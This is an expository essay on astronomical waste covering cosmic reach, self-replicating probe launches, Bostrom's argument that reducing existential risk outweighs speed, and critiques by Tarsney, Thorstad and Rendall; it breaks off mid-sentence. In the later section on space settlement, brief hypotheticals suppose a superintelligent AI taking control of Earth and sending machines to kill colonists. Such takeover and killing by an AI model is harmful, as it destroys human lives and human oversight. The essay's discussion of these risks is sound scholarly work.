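# Astronomical waste and the urgency of using the universe's resources

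## The reachable universe and the terms of the debate

Astronomical waste is the loss of value from leaving the universe's resources unused while humanity delays settling space. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea in a 2003 paper. Stars burn whether or not anyone collects their light, and the expansion of the universe permanently carries distant galaxies out of reach. If people could one day live good lives in those places, every year of delay prevents an enormous number of those lives. The debate is about whether it matters morally how soon humanity uses these resources, and what could go wrong if it hurries.

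Bostrom concluded that speed matters far less than making sure settlement happens at all. Another worry is who does the settling. In *Capturing the cosmos*, the physicist Jay Olson imagines small, dogmatic groups racing to launch the first spacecraft able to spread between galaxies, and points out that the decision can't be reversed after launch. How much weight either worry deserves depends partly on physics, because the reachable resources are finite and nobody yet knows how to collect them.

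### How far anyone could get

Space is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up. Gravity holds the 55 galaxies of our Local Group together, but everything beyond them recedes, and a light beam sent after a distant galaxy makes less and less headway. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, works out where the beam ends up. Cosmologists describe expansion with a scale factor, a(t), which equals 1 today and grows as space stretches. On a map that fixes every galaxy at its present distance, light crosses 1/a(t) light years in a year. The farthest it can ever get, starting now, is

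D = c ∫ dt / a(t), summed from today into the infinite future.

If a(t) grows exponentially, this sum has a finite limit. In the standard cosmological model, cosmic distances eventually double every 12 billion years. A universe already expanding at that pace would have D = 12/ln 2, or about 17.3 billion light years. Today's expansion rate is somewhat higher than its eventual value, so the true figure is lower, at 16.5 billion light years.

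Ord calls the sphere with that radius the affectable universe, the region that something leaving Earth now at light speed could eventually reach. It holds about 20 billion galaxies (Ord's calculation gives 17.5 billion, rounded up because galaxy counts are so uncertain). The observable universe has a radius of 46.4 billion light years and holds some 400 billion galaxies, so less than 5% of the galaxies now observable are still within reach. The others are visible only because their light set out long ago.

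The cosmic endowment, meaning all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use, is smaller still. Expanding at half the speed of light would halve the radius the civilisation could reach at light speed and cut the volume to an eighth, while expanding at a tenth of light speed would cut the volume to a thousandth. About 98% of the matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas spread so thinly between the galaxies that collecting it may be hopeless.

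All this assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, has a constant density, which some evidence now calls into question. Lahav and Shah (2026), in *ΛCDM in a courtroom*, put the evidence that dark energy changes over time at 3.2 to 3.4 standard deviations, down from 4.2 before astronomers improved the supernova data and short of the 5 that counts as a discovery. In *Stable cosmology under flexible covariances* (2026), looser assumptions about measurement error lower the significance only from 3.15 to 3.07. In the changing model that Lahav and Shah plot, matter dominates again in about 6 billion years and the expansion rate resumes falling towards zero. The sum for D would then grow without limit, and no galaxy would be permanently out of reach. That would remove one reason for haste, but Ord doubts it would make resources unlimited, since most matter may have decayed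 before anyone arrived and other civilisations would eventually block further expansion.

### How settlement might work

Colonising a galaxy would take only one successful landing by a self-replicating probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material at its destination and sends them onward. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) asked what it would take to launch such probes at every galaxy within range. They were interested in the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens. If humans could do this with few resources, older civilisations in millions of other galaxies could have done it already.

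Armstrong and Sandberg rely on technology that does not exist but breaks no known physical law. Their argument depends mainly on the assumptions that humans will eventually be able to do whatever nature already does, and that they can automate any task they can perform. Since an acorn weighing a gram can grow into a tree that makes more acorns, Armstrong and Sandberg think a 30-gram replicator is reasonable, including its computer and manipulator arms. Their upper bound is 500 tonnes, from a conservative 1980 design.

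The energy comes from the Sun, collected by a swarm of mirrors and collectors built from Mercury. Machines on the surface begin with one square kilometre of solar panels, which power them to mine material and launch it into space. There it becomes more collectors, which beam back more power. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the collectors are one-third efficient, that a tenth of the energy goes into lifting material, that each batch takes five years to process, and that half the planet is usable. Because growth is exponential, Mercury is dismantled in a little over 31 years, most of it in the last four.

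Launchers fixed in space, similar to very long electromagnetic guns, then launch the probes at 50% efficiency. The probes carry fuel only for braking. In the fusion-powered case, each probe weighs 15 tonnes and leaves at 80% of light speed, with 9 × 10²⁰ joules of kinetic energy. Two probes go to each of 762 million galaxies, for a total of 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun puts out 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and a sixth of that reaches the probes after losses in the collectors and launchers. Dividing the total energy by this usable power gives 21,600 seconds, the six hours of the title.

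| How the probe brakes | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Probe mass, 30 g replicator | Galaxies reached | Launch time, 30 g replicator | Launch time, 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
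| No rocket, coasting to a stop | 99% | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

These galaxy totals are not comparable with Ord's, because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies. They argue that a civilisation spread over a few stars could carry out the launch with a small share of its resources, and they don't expect anyone to divert the whole Sun to it.

### Doubts about feasibility

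Present technology falls far short of this. Reaching even the nearest star, Proxima Centauri, within 50 years would take 8.5% of light speed, about 1,500 times the speed of Voyager 1, and the astronomer Coryn Bailer-Jones (2026), in *The Physics of Interstellar Travel*, judges an uncrewed trip there still well beyond our capabilities. But that is weak evidence of what people could do in a thousand years. It is more useful to ask which parts of the design would fail even then, and Armstrong and Sandberg themselves name rocket efficiency and dust as the most vulnerable points.

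Braking is hard because, by the rocket equation, a rocket's change in speed equals its exhaust speed times the logarithm of the ratio between its starting and final mass. Bailer-Jones explains that a rocket that has to stop as well as start needs the square of that ratio, 10,000 instead of 100. A probe launched from a fixed gun only has to brake, but its mass is still very sensitive to exhaust speed. Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion case needs exhaust at 8.4% of light speed, while Project Daedalus, a detailed fusion-starship study from the 1970s, planned on 3.3%. At the lower exhaust speed, a probe that can stop a 30-gram replicator from 80% of light speed weighs about 8.6 billion tonnes, and the launch takes some 390,000 years of sunlight. If the probe travels at 50% of light speed, it weighs around 500 tonnes and the launch takes about seven hours of sunlight. So the conclusion that launching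 takes little energy seems to hold even with a much worse engine, though the slower probes would reach 116 million galaxies instead of 762 million.

Other ways of stopping also have drawbacks. Laser-driven sails have no brakes, according to Bailer-Jones, and magnetic sails, which could slow a probe by dragging against charged particles in space, would weigh tonnes, far too much for a craft of a few grams. Over very long distances, the expansion of space slows a coasting probe, but Ord estimates that relying on this would cut the reachable distance by as much as half.

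Dust is the more worrying problem. At 99% of light speed, a grain of about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a hand grenade, the most that Armstrong and Sandberg assume a probe could survive. They give each probe a cross-section of one square centimetre and estimate that about 31 must set out for each of the farthest galaxies if one is to arrive, which they round up to 40. The number needed grows exponentially with the density of dust. Ten times as many dangerous grains would raise it from 31 to roughly 700 trillion, and they concede that travel beyond the Local Group would then be problematic. The slower probes need only two launches per galaxy, so the remedy is again to travel more slowly. Shielding helps only up to a point. Bailer-Jones notes that no shield would stop the largest grains and that nobody has run impact experiments even at 5 to 10% of light speed.

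The machine then has to work on arrival, after millions of years in transit. Ord lists tougher construction, self-repair and greater numbers as options, and Olson favours sending many small, cheap, fallible probes so that a few survive. The collectors are also vulnerable. According to *Dust to Dust* (2026), a full swarm of them around a star would quickly grind itself to dust through collisions if left unguided on randomised orbits. This hardly affects a launch that takes hours, since operators can steer the collectors for that long. It matters more for anyone who hopes to use a star's energy for billions of years, and *Ground to Dust* (2025) raises the possibility that a wave of destruction would follow close behind the wave of settlement.

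These difficulties affect how fast, how far and how soon we could travel, but none of them makes the trip physically impossible. Armstrong and Sandberg thought artificial intelligence (AI) and self-replicating machines plausible within the next few millennia. Forethought's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) gives a much shorter timetable. It treats AI that can match people across the board as reasonably likely within our lifetimes, and assumes that such AI would compress the technological development that follows into years or decades. It also considers widespread settlement of space fairly likely in our lifetimes.

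### The moral vocabulary

Whether an empty galaxy is a loss depends on one's view of people who don't yet exist. On the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, including that of people who would not otherwise exist. On the person-affecting view, outcomes matter for how they affect people who exist or will exist anyway, and creating extra people is not in itself an improvement. Suppose settlers could fill a barren planet with a billion happy people or fly past it. Flying past would be a huge loss on the total view, but on the person-affecting view it would not be worse for anyone.

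Nobody knows how settlement would turn out, so most of the arguments use expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 people has an expected value of 100 lives, the same as saving 100 for certain. When billions of galaxies are at stake, a tiny change in probability can outweigh almost any ordinary concern, and some philosophers see that as a reason to distrust the method at this scale.

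An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The risk of a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would therefore qualify, even if everyone survived it.

Digital minds are minds that run on computers, whether copies of human brains or newly designed AI systems. They affect estimates of how many lives the universe could support because a given amount of energy might support many more of them than biological humans, and because they would be easier to send across space. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that the connections in a human brain amount to about 100 terabytes of data. A gram of diamond, with two kinds of carbon atom serving as ones and zeros, could in principle store that data for everyone in Britain. Ord thinks biological humans would find journeys between galaxies particularly difficult. Digital beings would not age,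 as Forethought points out, and their makers could choose what the beings want. It is an open question whether they would feel anything. If they would not, a galaxy full of them would contain no well-being, and on the total view there would be no reason to build it.

### Claiming and using

Claiming a resource means gaining control over it, while using it means spending its energy or matter for some purpose. On Earth people mostly claim things in order to use them fairly soon, but in space a resource could be claimed billions of years before it is used.

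Some motives would lead a civilisation to claim territory while using almost none of its resources. Armstrong and Sandberg describe "police probes", which a civilisation might station across most of the universe to stop rivals or its own breakaway groups from settling there. Olson reaches a similar conclusion about a movement that wanted the cosmos left alone. It could not rely on persuasion, because a single launch after a thousand years of restraint would defeat its purpose. It would have to occupy the worlds itself, sparingly, to keep everyone else off them.

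There may also be a reason to claim early and then wait. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information is proportional to temperature, and the universe is getting colder. Its background temperature is now 2.7 degrees above absolute zero and, by Ord's figures, will fall to about 10⁻³⁰ degrees over the next 1.4 trillion years. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculate that a civilisation that stayed dormant until then could do up to 10³⁰ times as much computing. Ord treats this as an upper bound, since hardware may not run reliably in such cold, and the physicist Charles Bennett and colleagues have questioned the whole strategy. Every galaxy outside the Local Group will be out of reach after about 150 billion years, so anyone following this plan would have to claim those galaxies more than a trillion years before making much use of them.

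The expansion of space sets a deadline for claiming distant galaxies. The deadline for using them is much looser because the smallest stars burn for trillions of years, although brighter stars will waste a great deal of light in the meantime. Claiming a galaxy can be morally risky even if no one uses it. A group that reaches a galaxy first and leaves it unused consumes almost none of its resources, yet it may have permanently decided whose values govern the place. That would be a case of lock-in, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely.

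## Bostrom's argument that safety matters more than speed

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates how many lives each second of delay prevents, then argues that this enormous number should have almost no influence on how fast humanity develops. He writes mainly for utilitarians who hold the total view.

### How many lives a delay prevents

The estimate covers only the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, which Bostrom takes to hold 10¹³ stars. A civilisation could reach far more than that, but the larger the region, the less sure anyone can be that aliens won't have settled part of it first. For the main figure he assumes that future people are digital minds, and that a computer built around a single star could perform 10⁴² operations per second. Simulating a human brain would take 10¹⁷ operations per second or less, and convincing surroundings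 would add little. So the supercluster could run

10¹³ stars × 10⁴² operations per second ÷ 10¹⁷ operations per second per brain = 10³⁸ brains at once.

If each of those brains lives for about a hundred years, a century without settlement prevents 10³⁸ lives. A century lasts about 3.2 billion seconds, so the loss is roughly 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹.

The second estimate counts only biological humans, so it doesn't depend on whether computers could host real people. With 10 billion people around an average star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people at a time, and each second of delay would prevent about 30 trillion lives (Bostrom says over 10 trillion). Ten billion per star may be too many, since most stars are small, dim red dwarfs and not all have Earth-like planets. The philosopher Christian Tarsney prefers 300 million, but in *The Epistemic Challenge to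 Longtermism* (2022) Tarsney also counts 200 trillion stars in the supercluster, twenty times Bostrom's figure. The two changes partly offset each other, and the loss comes to about 19 trillion lives per second.

Bostrom meant both figures to be low. The astronomer Milan Ćirković had already estimated the loss at 10⁴⁶ or more lives per century, assuming that a civilisation could use everything now going to waste. Bostrom thought that was too high for a lower bound because no known technology comes close to doing so.

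To count the lost lives as lost value, Bostrom assumes that they would be worth living. He considers this a weak assumption, since people commonly think that even present lives are worth living. He also assumes that well-being adds up, so that one person's happiness counts no less because many others are happy, and that it counts the same whenever it occurs. Views that value friendship, character or beauty besides happiness give the same result, as do views that partly value diversity, as long as some significant part of value keeps growing with the number of people.

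On these assumptions, settling space one second sooner would do more good than almost any charity could. This seems to favor developing technology as fast as possible.

### Why Bostrom puts safety first

The case for speed leaves out the possibility that settlement never happens. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that anyone could realistically cause or prevent last for years or decades. A delay therefore removes a sliver of the total, and an existential catastrophe removes all or most of it. Bostrom says that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. He doesn't show the calculation, but a simple formula reproduces it:

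U = pV(1 − d/T)

Here U is the expected value of the future, p is the chance of settlement, V is the value of settling without delay, d is the delay, and T is the time over which the opportunity lasts. Each year of delay costs the same share of V, namely 1/T. Now suppose that a slower and safer course raises the chance of settlement from p to p + Δp. The two courses are equally good when

(p + Δp)(1 − d/T) = p, which gives d = T × Δp / (p + Δp).

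If the chance rises from 99% to 100% and T is a billion years, d is exactly 10 million years. Since Bostrom speaks of billions of years, "over 10 million" is right. The answer depends heavily on T and somewhat less on p:

| Time the opportunity lasts (T) | Delay worth accepting to go from 99% to 100% | From 50% to 51% | From 10% to 11% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion years | 100 million years | 196 million years | 909 million years |
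| 1 billion years | 10 million years | 20 million years | 91 million years |
| 1 million years | 10,000 years | 20,000 years | 91,000 years |
| 100 years | 1 year | 2 years | 9 years |

Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point justifies a longer delay when that chance is low, because the proportional gain is larger. Going from 10% to 11% raises the expected value of the future by a tenth, while going from 99% to 100% raises it by about a hundredth.

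Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk should be a utilitarian's first, second, third and fourth priority. He simplifies the utilitarian instruction to maximise expected well-being to "Minimize existential risk!" He slightly overstates his case when he adds that even the smallest effect on the probability of settlement outweighs any effect on its timing. If T is a billion years and p is near 1, bringing settlement forward by a year is worth as much as raising its probability by one billionth, so a smaller safety gain would be worth less than the extra year.

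This threshold is easy to meet in practice. *Astronomical waste* (2023) makes a rough version of the comparison in an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can. The universe is about 10 billion years old, so it is unlikely to be losing much more than one part in 10 billion of its potential value per year. A decade of delay would then waste about a billionth of that value, whereas a 0.1% risk of catastrophe during that decade means an expected loss of a thousandth, a million times as much. The one-in-10-billion figure is a rule of thumb, and Ord's work on how fast galaxies become unreachable gives it a firmer basis.

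The formula also ignores anything that might go wrong during the wait. If there is a yearly chance h of a catastrophe that would prevent settlement for as long as it is delayed, each year of waiting reduces the expected value of the future by a fraction of about 1/T + h. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues against giving existential risk such a high priority, cites Ord's estimate that natural disasters such as asteroid impacts carry a one-in-ten-thousand risk over the next century. That is about one in a million per year, a thousand times the yearly loss from the waste itself if T is a billion years. Adding this risk has the same effect as cutting T to a million years, so a percentage point of safety justifies a delay of about 10,000 years instead of 10 million. If the danger from all sources stayed at 20% per century until settlement, the same percentage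 point would justify a delay of only four to nine years, for any starting chance above one half.

Whether h belongs in the sum depends on the kind of danger. Rendall (2024), in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, notes that asteroid strikes and nuclear war become more likely the longer we remain exposed to them, while a transition such as the arrival of superintelligent AI may be something humanity goes through once or not at all. Waiting doesn't by itself make such a transition more dangerous, and extra time to prepare might make it safer. A delay is therefore worthwhile only if people use it to lower some risk by more than the waiting adds.

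Discounting the future works the same way. Bostrom says his conclusion survives "some degree" of discounting, but the rate has to be very small. At 1% per year, each year of delay loses about 1% of the value, as though T were 100 years, so a percentage point of safety justifies only one year of delay. It would justify a century only if the discount rate were about 0.01% per year or less. Bostrom thinks the person-affecting view also gives more reason to hurry, since faster progress might let some people now alive see the benefits.

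### Delay, failure and flawed settlement

Astronomical waste here means the cost of *delayed* development, as in Bostrom's subtitle. Many later writers use the phrase for what humanity would lose if it never expanded, or expanded badly. The Forum's *Astronomical waste* gives several examples, including Carl Shulman's use of it for extinction by an asteroid, and suggests "astronomical stakes" for that meaning. LessWrong's *Astronomical waste* uses the term for the opportunities we lose "by not colonizing the universe", which could mean not yet or not ever. A reader who learns that astronomical waste matters more than anything else, and takes it to mean the cost of delay, will conclude that humanity should rush, which is the opposite of Bostrom's conclusion.

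It is also unclear what should count as success. In his abstract, Bostrom equates safety with the probability that colonisation eventually occurs. But his definition of existential risk also covers a permanent and drastic loss of potential. Filling every reachable galaxy with machines that feel nothing would count as colonisation, yet on the total view it would also be an existential catastrophe.

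A less extreme case is harder to place. Imagine settlers who have a mistaken moral view that they can never revise, and who achieve 90% of the value they could have achieved. They arrived on time, so this isn't a problem of delay. Whether the loss is drastic enough to be an existential catastrophe is a matter of judgement, because the 2003 paper has no cut-off. It is simple enough to add the missing quantity to the formula:

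U = pqV(1 − d/T)

where q is the share of the possible value that settlement achieves. Since p and q enter in the same way, an equal proportional gain in either is worth the same delay. Raising q from 90% to 91% would justify waiting about 11 million years if T is a billion. Making the whole future just one part in a million better would justify waiting about 1,000 years.

The philosopher Nick Beckstead thinks Bostrom's argument should have been about such changes. His *A relatively atheoretical perspective on astronomical waste* (2014) sets out the standard reasoning in steps. Humanity's future influence is astronomically large in expectation, so the expected value of the future is astronomical too, and making the most of humanity's long-term potential matters most. Some of our actions reduce existential risk by more than a negligible amount. Therefore the best action is mainly the one that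 most reduces existential risk.

Beckstead accepts the steps in Bostrom's argument about the size of the future but replaces the last ones. He argues that what matters most is how our actions change humanity's long-run path, including changes too small to be catastrophes. One of his examples is a scenario from Bostrom in which evolutionary pressures lower the quality of life for all later generations. Another is the possibility that advanced AI leads to lasting inequality in resources. Neither example is mainly a problem of too few people existing.

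Beckstead's version requires less agreement about population ethics. It rests on what he calls the Principle of Scale, that giving N future people better lives is N times as good as doing so for one. Someone who sees no value in creating extra people could still accept that. But one reader pointed out that many moral theories reject the principle, and that it can lead people to accept absurd gambles with tiny odds of vast rewards. Beckstead concedes that he has no argument that it holds for enormous numbers, but he sees no compelling reason why it should fail.

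Bostrom replied that many harmful changes of path already count as existential catastrophes, because the term includes getting permanently stuck in a radically worse state. He thought the concept was most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad, and less useful if they vary continuously between the two. He also mentioned the idea that a sufficiently good civilisation would drift towards the best path, so that early flaws would correct themselves. If so, Beckstead's smaller changes would matter much less. But relying on this is risky when the flaw concerns who owns the stars, because people who later wanted to correct it might have no way of taking them back.

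### Whether anyone can predict the effect

Raising p is a sensible priority only if people can tell which actions raise it. Tarsney examines this as a challenge to longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on effects in the very distant future. Forecasters get worse as they look further ahead, and it is hard to find anyone who has successfully predicted the future even centuries ahead. A later disaster may also destroy what an earlier effort saved.

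Tarsney compares spending $1 million on public health in poor countries with spending it on reducing existential risk. The first would buy about 10,000 years of healthy life. For the second, he deliberately makes a low estimate. He supposes that if all of humanity worked only on reducing the risk for a thousand years, it could raise its chance of surviving that period by one percentage point. The million dollars would buy 20,000 hours of work, about two trillionths of the total, so it would raise the chance of survival by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

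In his main model, settlement begins a thousand years from now and spreads at a tenth of light speed, so the number of settled stars grows roughly with the cube of time. Against this growth he sets a constant yearly rate, r, of events that would cancel the difference the money made. Such an event could be a later extinction, or the appearance of another civilisation that would have filled the gap anyway. The chance that the difference lasts for t years is e^(−rt), and the expected value of the spending is

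p × ∫ (value on Earth + value per star × stars settled by time t) × e^(−rt) dt

with p now standing for the tiny change in the chance of survival. Exponential decay eventually overwhelms cubic growth, but how soon depends on r. At one cancelling event per thousand years, the safety spending does about 0.03% as much good as the health spending. At one per 10,000 years it does 3.3 times as much, and at one per 100,000 years, 33,000 times as much. The two are equal at r = 0.000135 per year. If humanity never leaves the Solar System, r has to be about 11,000 times lower for safety spending to win, so this case for safety leans heavily on space.

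Tarsney finds the break-even rate plausible but not obviously met. Allowing for uncertainty strengthens the case for safety. Someone who gives only one chance in a thousand to interstellar settlement, and then only one in a thousand to a rate as low as one event per million years, should still rank safety about 47 times higher. But nearly all of this value depends on both a one-in-a-million scenario and a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance that the money makes any difference. Tarsney thinks it is reasonable to worry about letting such small probabilities settle the matter, though they would be much less extreme on a more optimistic view of what the money could achieve.

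Tarsney's figures can also be used to compare safety with speed. Even on the generous assumption that a year of all humanity's labour could bring settlement forward by a year, that is worth only a billionth of V if T is a billion years. On his pessimistic assumption, the same labour spent on safety raises the chance of survival by one in 100,000, which is worth about 10,000 times as much. This advantage disappears if catastrophes keep happening at a rate of about one per 100,000 years, because starting earlier then noticeably improves the chance of settling space before one occurs. The dispute about persistent danger therefore bears on Bostrom's ranking as well as on the comparison with public health.

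Tarsney's model also gives some support to Bostrom against Beckstead. Extinction is permanent, whereas later generations could undo a reform of institutions or values, or would have made it anyway. Efforts to prevent extinction may therefore have longer-lasting effects than reforms do. Space settlement could weaken this advantage if it fixed institutions in place, because the values of the first settlers might then last as long as extinction would.

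### Whether the danger ever ends

Bostrom's argument assumes that a civilisation that avoids catastrophe now has billions of years ahead of it. Thorstad asks what happens if it doesn't. In his simplest model, every century of human existence is worth v, and every century carries the same risk r of extinction. Let W be the expected value of the future. Humanity survives the century with probability 1 − r, after which it has gained v and faces a future just like the one it faced before. So

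W = (1 − r)(v + W), which gives W = v(1 − r)/r.

At a 20% risk per century, the whole future is worth four centuries, and at 0.1% it is worth 999. Removing this century's risk completely would raise the future's value from W to v + W. The gain is only v, the value of one century, because the danger resumes afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century. In this model, the value of reducing the risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is, although people who believe the risk is very high often treat that as a reason to give it priority.

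The argument is stronger if the future grows more valuable over time, but mostly for people who think the risk is low. The value of each century might grow with the cube of time if settlers kept spreading in all directions. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would then be worth about 60 times the value of the present century if the risk is 20% per century, and about 75 million times if it is 0.2%. Thorstad warns against assuming such growth for long periods, and his figures would be lower if expansion started late.

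Thorstad thinks the best way around this problem is to suppose that humanity is in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called the time of perils, a dangerous period that ends if humanity gets through it. If a 20% risk per century lasts for two centuries and then drops to one in 10,000, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries. The same cut is worth 27 centuries if the danger lasts for ten centuries, and 0.1 if it lasts for fifty. The argument for safety therefore needs a short period of danger followed by a very large fall in risk, and Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting either of them weak. He does not consider the possibility that advanced AI might end the danger.

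Rendall replies that nobody needs to be confident of such a fall. He would give a 5 or 10% chance that something secures humanity's long-term survival, whether space settlement, a benevolent AI with a permanent advantage over its rivals, or a development no one has foreseen. If there is a 5% chance that the danger lasts two centuries and is followed by a billion safe years, with each century worth no more than ours, then by Thorstad's own formula, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 8,000 centuries, even if the other 95% of cases contribute nothing. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* similarly argues that one can cancel out the value of a very large future only by believing that the odds of bringing the risks close to zero are themselves close to zero. This seems a strong answer to Thorstad's model, although Rendall admits that the 5 or 10% is just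 his subjective judgement.

Thorstad and Rendall also disagree about whether settling space would end the danger. Thorstad accepts that it would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession. But Ord estimates the total risk from natural causes at one in ten thousand, compared with one in six for existential risk as a whole, most of which comes from human activity. Thorstad doubts that a superintelligent machine in control of the Earth would find itself "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists". Settlements light years apart might have time to prepare for a disaster elsewhere, but this protection is millennia away. At a 20% risk per century, humanity would have only an 11% chance of surviving even the first thousand years.

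Rendall's *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024) defends the claim that distance would protect space settlements. War between remote settlements would be difficult and probably pointless, as it once was between Europe and the Americas. Harmful information can travel at light speed, but someone has to receive it, and some groups would move away for religious or moral reasons and cut off contact. Humanity could have a long future even if only a minority survived.

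One reader thought that an AI capable of wiping out humanity on Earth could also send a machine to kill the colonists, who would be easier targets in a harsher place, and noted that a present-day spacecraft takes only about ten years to reach Pluto. Another argued that every new colony would add to the chance that someone creates a weapon able to destroy them all. Rendall replied that attackers probably wouldn't have the advantage over interstellar distances. His case looks much better for settlements around other stars than for a few bases in the Solar System, which are all that could plausibly exist within the next century or two.

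If settlement ended the danger, hurrying could raise p, so anyone following Bostrom's maxim would have to consider it. If the risk is 20% per century and independent settlements would remove all of it, establishing them 50 years sooner would avoid a risk of about 11%, and would be worth doing unless the rush added more risk than that. If the settlements would protect only against natural disasters, establishing them 50 years sooner would avoid a risk of about 0.005%, and even a slightly reckless programme would do more harm than good.

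## What each year of delay costs physically

How long a delay is worth accepting for safety depends on how quickly the opportunity shrinks, which Bostrom puts only at billions of years. We can get a better figure from physics, but the losses to receding galaxies, wasted starlight and rival civilisations happen at very different rates, and the loss to rival civilisations is by far the least certain.

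### Galaxies slipping out of range

The affectable universe has a radius of 16.5 billion light years, which shrinks by about one light year per year because light that leaves a year later has one year less to travel. A sphere's volume shrinks three times as fast as its radius in proportional terms, so the fraction lost each year is 3 ÷ 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion. Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion. The loss averages about three galaxies a year, but it is uneven because gravity binds galaxies into groups that cross the boundary together.

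The shares in the table below are Ord's, rounded to one significant figure (the loss after a billion years is closer to 17%). The galaxy counts are those shares multiplied by the 20 billion galaxies reachable at light speed, and by the 20 million reachable at a tenth of light speed.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Galaxies lost, travelling at light speed | Galaxies lost, travelling at 10% of light speed |
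|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 4 million | 4,000 |
| 10 million years | 0.2% | 40 million | 40,000 |
| 100 million years | 2% | 400 million | 400,000 |
| 1 billion years | 20% | 4 billion | 4 million |
| 10 billion years | 80% | 16 billion | 16 million |
| 150 billion years | 99.9999997% at light speed | all but 55 | all but 55 |

The share of reachable galaxies lost with each year of delay hardly depends on travel speed. A craft that keeps up a constant fraction f of light speed always goes f times as far as a light beam that left with it, whenever the two set out, so delay shrinks the spheres that the craft and the light can reach by the same factor. At a tenth of light speed, a civilisation can reach only a thousandth as many galaxies as at light speed, so it loses about one every 300 years instead of three every year.

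This stops working below about 2% of light speed, where the reachable region is so small that the result depends on which galaxies are nearby. Below about 0.2%, a craft may never escape the Milky Way. Slower craft also have less time to leave. Ord estimates that the Local Group becomes isolated for craft at 2% of light speed after about 80 billion years, rather than 150 billion.

Ord puts the absolute loss at thousands of stars every second, but he thinks the proportion matters more for most purposes, because any benefit of waiting would also apply to all the galaxies that settlers reach. Suppose a year of preparation made everything settlers ever did one part in 5 billion better. Across 20 billion galaxies, that improvement would be worth about four galaxies, roughly as many as the year's delay would lose. The loss looks overwhelming only if it is counted in galaxies while the benefit is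 counted as a percentage.

Waiting for faster spacecraft is even more worthwhile, because the number of reachable galaxies grows with the cube of speed. On the standard cosmological model, a civilisation that could leave today at 50% of light speed would reach as many galaxies if it waited almost 8 billion years and then left at 80%. In the break-even formula, T is about 5.5 billion years, so raising the chance of survival from 99% to 100% would be worth a delay of about 55 million years.

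### Starlight that nobody uses

Together, the stars in the affectable universe give off about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts. In one second they release as much energy as humanity would use in 10²⁶ years at its present rate. Ord doesn't turn this into a yearly share of the total, but his other figures make it possible. He puts the number of stars between 10²¹ and 10²³, with an average mass half that of the Sun, and says that less than 0.1% of their mass will ever leave them as light. With the lowest star count and the full 0.1%, the sums are:

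energy the stars will ever radiate = 10²¹ stars × 10³⁰ kg × 0.001 × c² ≈ 9 × 10⁶⁴ joules

energy radiated in a year = 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts × 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10⁵⁴ joules

That is about one part in 70 billion per year, or one-thirteenth the rate at which galaxies are being lost. The estimate is rough. It would be 100 times smaller if 100 times as many stars gave off the same light, and larger if stars will radiate well under 0.1% of their mass.

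Because space is expanding, leaving a year later means arriving more than a year later. Even at light speed, it would take up to 30 billion years to reach the nearest half of the reachable galaxies, and leaving a year later for the farthest of these would delay arrival by about five years. But many of today's stars will have burnt out by then, and the dim red dwarfs that remain will waste much less light each year.

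Starlight may also be the wrong measure of usable energy. Matter spiralling into a black hole turns 5.7% of its mass into light, at least 57 times the share that a star radiates in its whole life. For a civilisation that could use this energy, a burnt-out star would be almost as valuable as a new one, and a year's wasted starlight would be only about one part in 4 trillion of the energy it could draw from stars. Ord admits that the engineering obstacles are serious. If they prove insurmountable, the figure goes back to one part in 70 billion, which is still too small a yearly loss to matter much.

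### Other civilisations getting there first

Both of these rates assume that no other civilisations exist. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) model a universe with "grabby" civilisations, which by definition all expand at the same speed, visibly change the regions they control, and hold those regions unless another grabby civilisation displaces them. No civilisation that sees an empty sky, as ours does, can arise inside such a region.

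Hanson and colleagues start from the puzzle of why we appeared so early. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them about two thousand times as long, so most of the chances for life seem to lie in the future. Our early appearance is even more puzzling if evolution has to pass through several "hard steps", each so improbable that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n such steps within a time T is proportional to Tⁿ, so with six hard steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% of advanced life should then appear later than us, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable beyond 50 billion years.

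They explain our early arrival by a deadline. If grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, anyone who finds it empty must have come early. The model needs three inputs:

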